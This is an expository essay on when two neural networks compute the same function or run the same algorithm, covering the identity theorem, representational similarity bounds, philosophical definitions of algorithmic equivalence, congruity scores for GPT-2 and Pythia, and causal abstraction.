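Networks A and C agree on every number up to 10 and then diverge. This can't happen if both networks are real-analytic functions. A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals a power series *a*₀ + *a*₁*h* + *a*₂*h*² + …, where *h* is the distance from the point. Tanh, the exponential function and the logistic function s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) are real-analytic, and so is any network that only adds, multiplies and applies such functions. ReLU is not, because of its bend at zero.

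According to the identity theorem, two real-analytic functions of real inputs that agree exactly on an open region agree everywhere. To see why for one input, suppose the difference between two analytic networks is zero from 0 to 10. All its derivatives at 10 must also be zero, because the difference is zero just to the left. Every coefficient of its power series at 10 is then zero, so the difference stays zero for some distance to the right. We can repeat this argument at any point where the agreement supposedly ends, so the networks agree on every input.

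In exact arithmetic, GPT-2 is a real-analytic function of the vectors that stand for its tokens. By the identity theorem, if two copies with different weights agreed exactly on even a tiny open region of these vectors, they would agree on every input of the same length. The theorem doesn't apply to agreement on the tokens' own vectors, because these are separate points and contain no open region. Two analytic functions can agree at infinitely many separate points and still differ elsewhere. For example, sin(πx) matches the zero function at every whole number but equals 1 at x = 0.5. Other methods can sometimes prove uniqueness from separate inputs. *On the equivalence of two-layered perceptrons with binary neurons* does so for certain two-layer networks with binary inputs, in the limit where input units vastly outnumber hidden neurons.

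The theorem also requires exact agreement. We can add a neuron that contributes 5s(10(x − 12)) to the output of any real-analytic network with one input.

| x | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00000000000000002 |
| 10 | 0.00000001 |
| 11 | 0.0002 |
| 12 | 2.5 |
| 14 | 5.0 |

The old and new networks agree to within about 0.00000001 on every input up to 10, but differ by about 5 at x = 14. A stricter tolerance doesn't rule this out, because replacing the 10 in front of the bracket with 100 makes the difference at x = 10 far smaller. On a computer, rounding can even remove that difference. If the original network returns x, its outputs just below 10 are 32-bit numbers about 0.000001 apart, and adding 0.00000001 changes none of them. The two networks then agree exactly on every 32-bit number up to 10, but still differ at 14.

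Fefferman's method is just as sensitive. The new neuron barely changes the outputs measured at x below 10, but it adds a row of points in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite, the nearest about 0.3 from x = 12.

### Stored answers and unrolled loops

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers have written down sensible conversations for everything a person could type within a set time. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. Block argued that the machine would not be intelligent however well it talked, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. The example is useful whether or not he was right about intelligence, because the machine could give the same reply to every input as one that works out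 its replies.

We can build a small ReLU network on the same principle. For any whole number *n*,

ReLU(x − *n* + 1) − 2ReLU(x − *n*) + ReLU(x − *n* − 1)

equals 1 when x is *n* and 0 when x is any other whole number. If we build this group of neurons for each *n* from −10 to 10 and multiply each group by a stored answer, |*n*|, the network returns the right absolute value for all 21 whole numbers. On the input 3, only the group for 3 contributes. The network also agrees with A at every point between these numbers, because its graph joins the stored answers with straight lines. At 11, where no answer is stored, it returns 0.

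A common reply to Block is that nobody could build such a table for a large domain. His argument only needs a machine that is possible in principle, but claims about real networks can take physical limits into account. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 4 × 10⁸⁴ prompts of 18 tokens, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, or about 4 billion bits at 32 bits each, so it can't store a separate answer for every prompt and has to use the same weights for many of them.

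A limit on the number of successive steps rules out some algorithms too. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has only 12 layers to run before it produces each token. Suppose a model of this size has to give the first digit of the sum of two 100-digit numbers as its first token. A carry from the right-hand end may have to travel 100 places, which is too far if each layer moves it by one. A quicker method first works out whether each digit position produces a carry, passes one on or stops it. It then combines neighbouring positions into blocks of two, four, eight and so on, so 100 digits need only seven rounds of combining. If the model always got the first digit right, we would know without looking inside that it doesn't use the one-place-per-layer method.

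These limits narrow the candidates, but they rarely leave just one. A and B are both tiny and fast. A table for a small domain also takes little space. There are 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, and storing each sum in 8 bits takes 80,000 bits, a tiny fraction of the size of the smallest GPT-2. So although size limits rule out a table for every input the model might receive, the model could still store the sums that researchers are likely to test and use another method for longer numbers.

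A recurrent network and a feed-forward network can also give the same outputs while differing inside. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step. If we know that it will run for five steps, we can copy its weights into five successive layers and give each layer one item of the input. The resulting feed-forward network has no loop and gives the same outputs for those five steps, though it would need another layer to handle a sixth item. Damaging a weight in the recurrent network affects all five steps, whereas damaging one copy of that weight in the feed-forward network affects only one.

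*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every recurrent network and any fixed number of steps, there is a feed-forward network with the same input-output behaviour. It also constructs two noisy four-unit networks, one with loops and one without, whose outputs have the same probabilities after two steps, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that point can tell them apart. If the looped network is the real one, recording a single internal unit should give odds of 20 to 1 in its favour after about 17 trials.

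The outputs can still determine the weights if we compare recurrent networks only with each other. Albertini and Sontag (1993), in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, proved this for continuous-time networks under mild conditions. Their theorem covers only recurrent networks, so it doesn't rule out a feed-forward network with the same outputs.

### Language models with nearly the same outputs

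At its last layer, a language model turns the text so far, x, into a list of numbers f(x). It also has a list g(y) for every token y. To score a token, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. These scores are called logits, and each token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier theorem about two models that agree on the probability of every token after every text. If the lists f(x) and g(y) are varied enough, f in one model is an invertible linear transformation of f in the other. We can't expect a closer match, because doubling every number in f and halving every number in g leaves all the logits unchanged.

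The theorem doesn't need an open region of inputs, so it applies to text. For any two tokens y and y₀,

ln p(y | x) − ln p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

If f(x) has *M* numbers, then *M* suitable tokens give *M* equations, which determine f(x) once we know g. GPT-2 easily meets this condition, as its vocabulary has far more tokens than f(x) has numbers. But the theorem only covers the last layer, so two models could have exactly the same f(x) and calculate it by different steps.

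Nearly equal probabilities guarantee much less than exactly equal ones. Suppose two models both give "cat" a probability of 0.9999. The first gives "dog" 0.00009 and "chair" 0.00001, and the second swaps these values. The KL divergence between the models is only about 0.0002, but the log-ratio of "dog" to "chair" is 2.2 in the first model and −2.2 in the second. Representations depend on such ratios, including those between tokens that almost never appear.

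Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when their representations are far from any linear transformation of each other. They rearrange the vectors for the possible answers and then lengthen them, which makes both models increasingly certain of the same answer while f stays fixed. When they multiplied the length by six in a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a standard measure of linear similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, stayed at about 0.001 or below. Low training loss doesn't prevent this. If each input has a single right answer, two models can both have a loss arbitrarily close to the minimum and still have dissimilar representations.

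The paper also describes image classifiers in which f(x) had only two numbers. In one, the images of trucks lay between those of cars and ships, and in another they lay between those of cars and horses. The two classifiers had nearly the same test loss, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. They therefore illustrate the rearrangement, but their outputs were not nearly equal.

To get a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues use a stricter distance that compares how log-probabilities vary across inputs and answers, including unlikely answers. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2*M*ε. Dissimilarity essentially ranges from 0 to 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2*M*). For the two image classifiers, ε would have to be below 0.25, but the measured distance was about 1.55. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*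 (2026) proves a related guarantee for last-layer representations when the logits are close. A bound that starts from KL divergence is too loose to be useful in practice.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends near-uniqueness, apart from rigid transformations such as rotations, to earlier layers of several kinds of model, including those that predict the next token. The guarantee requires that the later layers not stretch or shrink small differences by more than a limited factor. Vlačić and Bölcskei's three extra neurons would break this condition because they reduce every difference to zero.

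*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) proves that, under smoothness and other conditions, each input token has a similar influence on two models' predictions if the models' logits stay close when the input changes slightly at any one position. The influences are derivatives, so these changes have to be smaller than the step from one token to another, and close logits on ordinary text alone don't show that this requirement is met. In experiments, pairs of models with closer logits also gave each token more similar amounts of attention. The theorem covers only influence, not attention, which is part of a model's internal calculation.

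## When do two programs run the same algorithm?

Networks A and B both compute |x|, but most people would say they use different steps. In 2001, the logician Richard Shore asked for an exact definition of when two programs, even in different languages, express the same algorithm rather than merely compute the same function. He listed this among problems that were "probably pie-in-the-sky".

The relation "same algorithm" would have to be looser than "same program", since renaming a variable changes a program's text but not its method, and stricter than "same function", which ignores the steps. Shore also wanted it to be an equivalence relation, one that sorts programs into separate groups, so if P runs the same algorithm as Q, and Q the same as R, then P must run the same algorithm as R.

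Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, argue that no equivalence relation on programs holds exactly when two programs run the same algorithm. They point out that competent people disagree about particular cases, that the answer changes with the purpose of the comparison, and that a chain of trivial changes can connect plainly different algorithms. They consider only programs that run step by step without outside interaction. This strengthens their case, because a relation that worked for all programs would also have to work for these.

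### Euclid's algorithm on 48 and 18

Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two numbers. The usual modern version divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is 0. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. Blass and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the remainder with the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller. For 48 and 18, the remainder is 12, but the distance is 6 because the nearest multiple of 18 is 54.

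| Step | Remainder version | Subtraction version | Nearest-multiple version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (48, 18) | (48, 18) | (48, 18) |
| 1 | remainder 12, leaves (18, 12) | (30, 18) | distance 6, leaves (18, 6) |
| 2 | remainder 6, leaves (12, 6) | (12, 18) | distance 0, answer 6 |
| 3 | remainder 0, answer 6 | (12, 6) | |
| 4 | | (6, 6), answer 6 | |

The remainder and subtraction versions can reasonably be called different algorithms, because the subtraction version takes more steps and a child who can't yet divide could still use it. But most mathematicians would call either one "the Euclidean algorithm". They use the same name for the nearest-multiple version, although on 48 and 18 it shares no pair of numbers with the remainder version after the starting pair.

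Whether the remainder and subtraction versions differ depends on which operations count as single steps. They clearly differ if finding a remainder is one step. But suppose we write both for a Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer, and represent each number by a row of that many marks. The natural way to divide 48 by 18 is then to remove 18 marks at a time, which leaves 30 and then 12. The subtraction version already does this, so the two become the same program. Blass and colleagues reject such low-level languages for comparing algorithms because the choice of language would settle the question in advance.

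Matching intermediate values on one input doesn't show that two programs run the same algorithm either. Blass and colleagues extract another method from an abstract proof that a greatest common divisor exists. It starts with one of the two numbers as its candidate answer and divides both original numbers by it. If either division leaves a remainder, that remainder becomes the new candidate. On 48 and 18, starting from 18, the candidates are 18, 12 and 6, so the method finds the same values as the remainder version. But on 18 and 13, the remainder version finds 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0, whereas this method starts from 13 and finds 5, 3 and 1. Blass and colleagues think it uses a different idea from Euclid's, but they don't guarantee that everyone would agree.

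### What the comparison is for

The same person may also answer this question differently on different occasions. Suppose we have programs for *f* and *g*, and we want *f*(*g*(x)). We can compute *g*(x), store it, and run the program for *f* on it, or we can store none of it and recompute each character whenever the program for *f* needs it. In the case that Blass and colleagues describe, storing takes time proportional to the length of the input, and generally memory proportional to it too. Recomputing needs memory proportional only to the logarithm of the length, but the time generally grows with the square of the length.

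On a device with little memory, these are different algorithms because only one of them will run, but on a large computer the choice between them may be a programming detail. A mathematician who wants to extend Euclid's algorithm from numbers to polynomials can ignore time and memory, but needs each division to leave a remainder smaller than the divisor. This is also true of polynomials if we measure size by degree.

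### From quicksort to insertion sort in small steps

Even one person with one purpose may not have an equivalence relation in mind. Quicksort sorts a list by choosing an element, separating the smaller elements from the larger ones, and sorting each part the same way. Insertion sort takes the elements one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Programmers often combine the two by stopping quicksort when a part has *M* or fewer elements and finishing with insertion sort.

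Few people would say that changing *M* from 10 to 11 produces a new algorithm. But on a list of 1,000 elements, *M* = 1 gives plain quicksort, and *M* = 1,000 gives plain insertion sort because the program never splits the list. If each of the 999 small changes preserves the algorithm, quicksort and insertion sort are the same algorithm. Blass and colleagues describe a similar chain from mergesort to insertion sort, based on how one of them alphabetizes exam papers. Together, the two chains would make all three the same algorithm.

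This is the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else. The chain shows that an exact equivalence relation must either put quicksort and insertion sort in the same group or treat some tiny change in *M* as a change of algorithm. It doesn't show that the two are the same algorithm, just as the puzzle doesn't show that heaps don't exist.

The chain also depends on the domain. If the programs must sort lists of every length, no value of *M* gives insertion sort, because some lists are always longer than *M*. Blass and colleagues note that the chain from mergesort likewise never reaches insertion sort if the number of papers is unlimited. This objection to the chain doesn't apply to a language model with a fixed context window, because the window limits the length of every list it can receive.

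### Yanofsky's list of harmless changes

Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, defines an algorithm as the set of all programs that express it. He compares this to fractions, where 3/5 and 6/10 are different pairs of whole numbers but the same rational number. To decide which programs belong together, he lists changes that leave a program "essentially" the same:

- two unrelated processes can run in either order
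- a loop that runs *n* times can run *n* − 1 times, with the last round written out separately
- two unrelated calculations can share a loop or have one each
- a calculation can be left out if the program ignores its result

Two programs express the same algorithm if some chain of these changes connects them. This is an equivalence relation by construction, and it avoids the problem with quicksort because changing *M* isn't on the list. But people could dispute which changes belong on the list. Under the last rule, a program that evaluates a chess position and then returns 0 regardless of the result expresses the same algorithm as a program that just returns 0. Someone concerned with running time might disagree, because the first program does more computation.

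Yanofsky doubts that his list is complete and calls the choice subjective. He accepts any relation between two extremes, one where every program is its own algorithm and one where all programs for a function share an algorithm. His programs cover only the primitive recursive functions, which roughly means that the number of rounds in every loop must be fixed before the loop starts. Euclid's algorithm stops when the remainder reaches 0, so we would have to rewrite it with a preset number of rounds, some of which do nothing. The later *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) relies on sets of programs that share an algorithm having a more manageable structure than the programs themselves.

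### Moschovakis's equations

Moschovakis (2021), in *Elementary recursive algorithms*, represents algorithms by systems of equations, called recursors. The equations define functions in terms of each other and of specified primitive operations. With rem(y, x) for the remainder of y divided by x, the remainder version of Euclid's algorithm needs one equation:

gcd(y, x) = x if rem(y, x) = 0, and gcd(x, rem(y, x)) otherwise.

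Before comparing two systems, we rewrite each in a standard form that gives every nested calculation its own name. The rule "add 2 to x, then subtract 1" becomes "*q* − 1, where *q* = x + 2". The rule "add 1 to x" has no nested calculation, so it stays as it is. Two systems express the same algorithm if we can turn one system's equations into the other's by reordering and renaming them. These two rules express different algorithms because only one of them has an equation for *q*.

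We can apply this standard to small networks, with addition, subtraction, negation, multiplication by fixed numbers and ReLU as primitives. Describing network A then requires names for ReLU(x), −x and ReLU(−x), while describing B requires names only for ReLU(x) and 2ReLU(x), so the two run different algorithms. Swapping A's two neurons only reorders the equations, so it preserves the algorithm. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the intermediate values and therefore the algorithm, which few people who work with networks would want.

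The equations leave open how a machine solves them, which Moschovakis admits is a weakness. But he thinks step-by-step descriptions specify too much. Mergesort splits a list in half, sorts each half by the same method and merges the results, and a few equations can express this. A step-by-step program also has to specify details such as which half to sort first and where to store the other. Many such programs carry out mergesort, and it is hard to say why any one of them should be *the* algorithm.

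### Gurevich's states and steps

Gurevich, one of the three critics of Shore's request, had earlier proposed a strict relation called behavioural equivalence. He describes an algorithm by its possible states, its starting states and the rule that takes each state to the next. Two algorithms are behaviourally equivalent if all three are identical. He proved that every algorithm of this kind is behaviourally equivalent to an abstract state machine, a type of program that can treat a complicated operation such as division as one step.

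Blass and colleagues consider this relation useful but too strict as a definition of "the same algorithm". The remainder and subtraction versions of Euclid's algorithm are not equivalent under it because they go through different states. Even renaming a variable breaks equivalence because it changes the set of states.

Behavioural equivalence ignores what happens inside a step. Blass and colleagues describe a decision tree with 63 yes-or-no questions, only six of which matter on any one run. One program can follow the tree and look up six answers. Another can look up all 63 and have a separate rule for each of the 2⁶³ possible combinations. If each program does this in one step, the two are behaviourally equivalent. Anyone who cares about the number of lookups has to record them in the state.

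Whether two neural networks count as equivalent depends on what we count as a step. If the whole forward pass is one step, and we record only the input and output, all networks that compute the same input-output function are behaviourally equivalent. If each layer is a step, even swapping two neurons breaks the equivalence, because the same activations then appear in different positions in the state.

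### Pylyshyn's weak and strong equivalence

All three theories need someone to choose the basic operations. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Computation and Cognition* (1984) that a real system has its own basic operations, which he called its functional architecture, and that experiments can help to identify them. In his terms, two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function. They are strongly equivalent if they also run the same algorithm using the same basic operations. This is a stricter requirement than sharing a description at Peacocke's level 1.5.

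One of Pylyshyn's tests for strong equivalence compares running times across inputs. Brains and computers run at different speeds, so only the pattern of times matters. The remainder version of Euclid's algorithm takes seven divisions for 34 and 21, but only one for 48 and 1. The subtraction version takes seven subtractions for 34 and 21, and 47 for 48 and 1. If all divisions take about the same time, and likewise all subtractions, we can tell the versions apart by their running times, because the remainder version is slower on 34 and 21 and the subtraction version is slower on 48 and 1. But if the machine divides by repeated subtraction, its times could look much like those of the subtraction version. So running times are evidence about an algorithm only if we know something about the machine's basic operations.

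Psychologists have applied the same reasoning to people. In 1966, Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise up to six digits and then say whether another digit was among them. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, which suggested that people checked the digits one by one. However, checking all the digits at once could produce the same pattern if the checking slows down as the list grows.

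Pylyshyn's other main test, cognitive penetrability, helps identify the basic operations. An operation is cognitively penetrable if a person's beliefs or goals can change it in a way that makes sense given the content of those beliefs or goals. Pylyshyn held that basic operations can't be penetrable. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after we measure them. The process behind the illusion could therefore be part of the functional architecture. People take longer to shift their attention between distant points on an imagined map than between close ones, but Pylyshyn reported that this effect disappeared under different instructions. He concluded that it came from what people know about real distances, not from a basic operation of imagery.

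The timing test doesn't work on a single forward pass of an ordinary network, because the network does the same arithmetic for every input of a given length. An easy sum takes as long as a hard one, apart from small hardware variations. We can still count tokens when a language model writes out its working before it answers, but the count measures the written procedure rather than the steps inside each pass.

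When a network takes the same time on every sum, its errors can partly replace running times as evidence of which algorithm it uses. For example, a 12-layer network that moves a carry by one digit per layer should do badly on sums where a carry travels much further than 12 digits, whereas one that combines blocks of digits should not.

Penetrability carries over to language models in a modified form, because we can give them new information in the prompt. We could tell a model that "+" means "multiply" and see whether its answers change accordingly. If they don't, the model may be using a fixed routine for addition, or it may have misinterpreted the instruction. An ordinary image classifier receives only images, so we can't give it information this way. We already know the lowest-level operations of both kinds of network, so the test could only help identify larger routines that the network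 uses as fixed units.

### Comparing networks through their variants

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They define an "interpretation" as an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail, and its "implementations" as all the models that fit it. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. This is an equivalence relation, as Shore wanted, but only for a fixed level of detail. The approximate version allows the two sets of implementations to differ by a small distance, and these distances can add up over a chain of comparisons.

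Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample. They find parts of a model that don't affect its behaviour on a task and alter them, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then measure how well linear maps can turn one model's activations into another's, in both directions.

In each round, model 1 scores a point if its activations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of model 2. Model 2 scores a point in the same way. If the two models share a method, each should resemble the other about as often as its own variant, so together they should average one point per round. If their methods differ, they should average close to two. For an average of *m* points per round,

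congruity = 1 − |*m* − 1|.

If model 1 scores in 90% of rounds and model 2 in 80%, *m* is 1.7 and the congruity is 0.3. A high congruity is meant to show that the two models' variants are hard to tell apart, but the congruity can also be 1 when they are easy to tell apart. Suppose model 1's variants are nearly identical, while model 2's variants differ more from each other than from model 1. Then model 1 scores in every round and model 2 in none, so *m* and the congruity are both 1.

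### Six ways to detect a permutation

Sun and Toneva first tested the procedure on networks whose methods they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand and translated them into transformers. Four sort the list first. One then checks whether neighbouring numbers all differ by the same amount, and another checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two rely on counting. For example, one replaces each number with how many numbers in the list are smaller and looks for repeats, which works because ten numbers from 1 to 10 with no repeats must include all ten.

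For each solution, they trained 100 variants with between two and six layers, using a method designed to preserve the original steps. All 600 networks were right at least 96% of the time, so they largely agreed but didn't necessarily compute the same input-output function. Even the written solutions may not agree on every list. As described, the one that compares neighbouring differences would accept a list of ten 5s, because all the differences are 0.

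Congruity was high between networks built from the same solution. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. The intermediate score makes sense because the sorting solutions share their first step but differ in the final check. A yes-or-no relation like the one Shore wanted couldn't represent this partial overlap.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

The next test used two families of trained language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 used the same circuit for this task, while the Pythia models used a different circuit that was consistent across sizes.

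Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with those from a sentence in which the names were swapped. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. On 200 sentences, the average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. Two pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva couldn't fully explain why.

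If the result is reliable, researchers could study the method of a small Pythia model and apply their findings to one about 17 times as large. But models in the same family have similar architectures and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their methods differed. A stronger test would use models from one family that are known to solve a task in different ways.

Sun and Toneva also compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity averaged 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for sentence-ending punctuation, closing brackets and closing quotation marks, which all depend heavily on grammar. It was no different from the average for articles and prepositions.

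### What the score depends on

Sun and Toneva prove in several ways that without a fixed level of detail, the definition just means "same function". If we may describe any network as a single step from input to output, all networks with the same input-output function share an interpretation. We also can't count two methods as the same just because some network fits both. For example, a network that runs A and B side by side and averages their outputs returns |x|. We can map it to A by ignoring the half that runs B, or to B by ignoring the half that runs A.

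The choice of which parts to alter sets the level of detail. If an experimenter makes only tiny changes, each model is much closer to its own variant than to any separately trained model. Both models then score in every round, and the congruity is 0 even if they use the same method. Larger changes make the variants less alike and could raise the score. A congruity score therefore means little unless we know how the experimenter made the variants.

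Comparing networks with linear maps can also miss a shared method. One network might represent the time of day as a single number, and another as a position on a circle. No linear map turns the number into the circle, even if both networks use the time in the same way. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that linear similarity may be unsuitable for curved representations such as the circle.

Linear maps can also hide a difference in method. Network A's intermediate values are ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), while network B's are ReLU(x) and the input x. Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), we can get B's values from A's by subtraction, and A's from B's. An unrestricted linear fit would therefore show no difference between A and B. Sun and Toneva's formal definition doesn't allow the map to stretch distances, so it would give some difference, but that difference would reflect only the scale of the values, not the different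 steps.

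## What makes it true that a network implements a given algorithm?

Sun and Toneva could compare two networks without saying which algorithm either one runs. But most claims about the insides of networks name an algorithm, for example that a language model finds the subject of a sentence before it chooses the verb. Such a claim is true only if the network's activations match the algorithm's intermediate quantities in some way. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what kind of match is enough for a physical system to implement an algorithm, and the looser answers imply that almost every physical system implements almost every algorithm.

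### Stones, walls and counterfactuals

The loosest answer is the simple mapping view, which says that a system implements a computation if we can map its physical states to the computation's states so that the two go through the same sequence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) links this view to 1967 work by the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

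Such mappings are too easy to find. Suppose a stone cools from 30 to 27 degrees, one degree per minute, and a program switches between two states: on, off, on, off. If we call the stone "on" at 30 and 28 degrees and "off" at 29 and 27, it goes through the program's states in the right order. Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them) in this way. If the automaton has inputs and outputs, the object must have them too, but by the same argument, any object with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. John Searle argued in 1992 that the molecules in the wall behind him move in so many patterns that some pattern must match the steps of WordStar, a word processor. Philosophers call these triviality arguments because we learn nothing about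 a brain or a network from a claim that is true of every stone and wall.

One reply is that the labels on the stone cover only what happened. The program also determines what would have happened if it had started in the "off" state, but our labels don't cover a stone that starts at 40 degrees. David Chalmers accepted this reply in 1996 but showed that it isn't enough, because a stone with a clock and a dial attached could still implement every automaton that has no inputs. He therefore turned to combinatorial state automata, whose states are lists of components, like the digits in a calculator's memory. To implement one, a system needs a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the components do, so a single temperature can't stand for several digits that change separately.

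Chalmers's account depends on what counts as a part. If any grouping of molecules counts, the wall may still have the parts needed to implement the algorithm. Peter Godfrey-Smith and others have looked for restrictions to prevent this.

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account also requires a computing system to be a mechanism whose function is to manipulate its internal states according to a rule. A stone has no such function. The main difficulty is saying what gives a mechanism its function. A language model's function is plausibly to predict text, since engineers trained it for that. But training rewards only the outputs, so it doesn't obviously give any neuron the function of carrying a digit during addition. Piccinini's account can explain why a network computes and a stone doesn't, but it is less helpful for deciding which of two algorithms the network implements.

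### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues keep Chalmers's idea that an implementation mirrors the causal structure of an algorithm, and make it precise with the theory of causal abstraction. They describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that calculates its value from other variables. An intervention replaces some of these rules, usually by fixing a variable at a chosen value.

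Their main example is a small logic circuit, M. It has four inputs, *a*₁ to *a*₄, each 0 or 1. The variable *s*₁ is 1 if *a*₁ and *a*₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, and *s*₂ does the same for *a*₃ and *a*₄. The output is 1 if *s*₁ and *s*₂ are equal. M therefore consists of three XNOR gates, which check whether two digits are equal. Psychologists use the same task with pictures, asking whether two pairs are both matched or both mismatched. Humans and chimpanzees can learn it, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

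Let L be a detailed model, such as a network, and H a simpler one, such as M. We need a map τ from the states of L to the states of H, and a map ω from interventions on L to interventions on H. Together they form an exact transformation if, for every permitted intervention *i*,

τ(result of running L after *i*) = result of running H after ω(*i*).

If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, we get the same answer as if we translate the intervention and run the algorithm.

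A constructive abstraction divides L's variables into groups, one for each variable of H, and may leave some of L's variables out. Each group has its own map from its values to the values of the corresponding variable of H. H is a constructive abstraction of L if these maps give an exact transformation for interventions on whole groups.

Trained networks often spread a variable over neurons that also hold other variables. Suppose one neuron holds *s*₁ + *s*₂ and another holds *s*₁ − *s*₂. Neither neuron corresponds to *s*₁, but half the sum of their activations is *s*₁ and half the difference is *s*₂. To change *s*₁ from 1 to 0 when *s*₂ is 0, we must lower both activations from 1 to 0. Geiger and colleagues call a one-to-one redescription, such as replacing the two activations with *s*₁ and *s*₂, a translation. H is an abstraction under translation of L if it is a constructive abstraction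 of some translation of L.

Geiger and colleagues propose abstraction under translation as a necessary condition for implementation. Later in the paper they say they are inclined to treat it as sufficient too.

### The XNOR network by hand

Geiger and colleagues also give a ReLU network, N, that implements M neuron by neuron. Its first layer has four neurons, which compute ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄) and ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃). As in network A, the first two add up to the absolute difference *p* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂|, and the other two add up to *q* = |*x*₃ − *x*₄|. The second layer computes ReLU(*p* − *q*), ReLU(*q* − *p*), *p* and *q*. The output is

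ReLU(|*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*)),

and we read 0 as "yes" and any positive number as "no".

| Example input | *p* | *q* | Sum before the last ReLU | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | 0 | yes |

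Every binary input falls under one of these four cases, and the network's answers match M's. The minus sign before 0.99 is essential, although one copy of the paper prints the two weights without it. With +0.99, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) would give 1.98, so the network would answer "no" when both pairs differ.

To show that M is a constructive abstraction of N, we match *s*₁ with the first two neurons in the first layer and *s*₂ with the other two. Each variable is 1 if its two neurons have equal activations. Nothing in M corresponds to the second layer. On (1, 0, 0, 1), N outputs "yes". Suppose we replace the first two neurons' activations with their values on (1, 1, 0, 1), which are both 0. Then *p* becomes 0, *q* stays 1, and N outputs "no". In M, the same intervention changes *s*₁ from 0 to 1 while *s*₂ stays 0, and M also outputs "no". Any other exchange of activations between binary inputs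 leads to one of the four rows in the table, so the match is exact.

The match doesn't extend to all real inputs. Suppose *p* is larger than *q* and both pairs differ, so M's method gives "yes". The sum before the last ReLU is then *p* − *q* − 0.99*p* − 0.99*q* = 0.01*p* − 1.99*q*, which is positive when *p* is more than 199 times *q*. On (300, 0, 1, 0), *p* is 300 and *q* is 1, so N outputs 299 − 297.99 = 1.01 and wrongly answers "no". This happens because N keeps the size of each difference, whereas M only records whether there is one. The distinction doesn't matter as long as all inputs are 0 or 1.

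Geiger and others reported in 2024 that they couldn't match M's variables to groups of neurons in a network that had learned the task from examples. They could match them after rotating the space of a layer's activations, which is a translation like the one with the sum and difference.

### A second circuit with the same outputs

Geiger and colleagues then describe a circuit, M*, that gives the same outputs as M through different variables. M* has two internal variables. The first, *d*₁, is 1 if *a*₁ and *a*₂ are equal, just like *s*₁. The second, *d*₂, calculates the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies *d*₂ and does not use *d*₁.

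Simple interventions distinguish the circuits. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), both output 1. If we force *s*₁ to 0, M outputs 0, but if we force *d*₁ to 0, M* still outputs 1.

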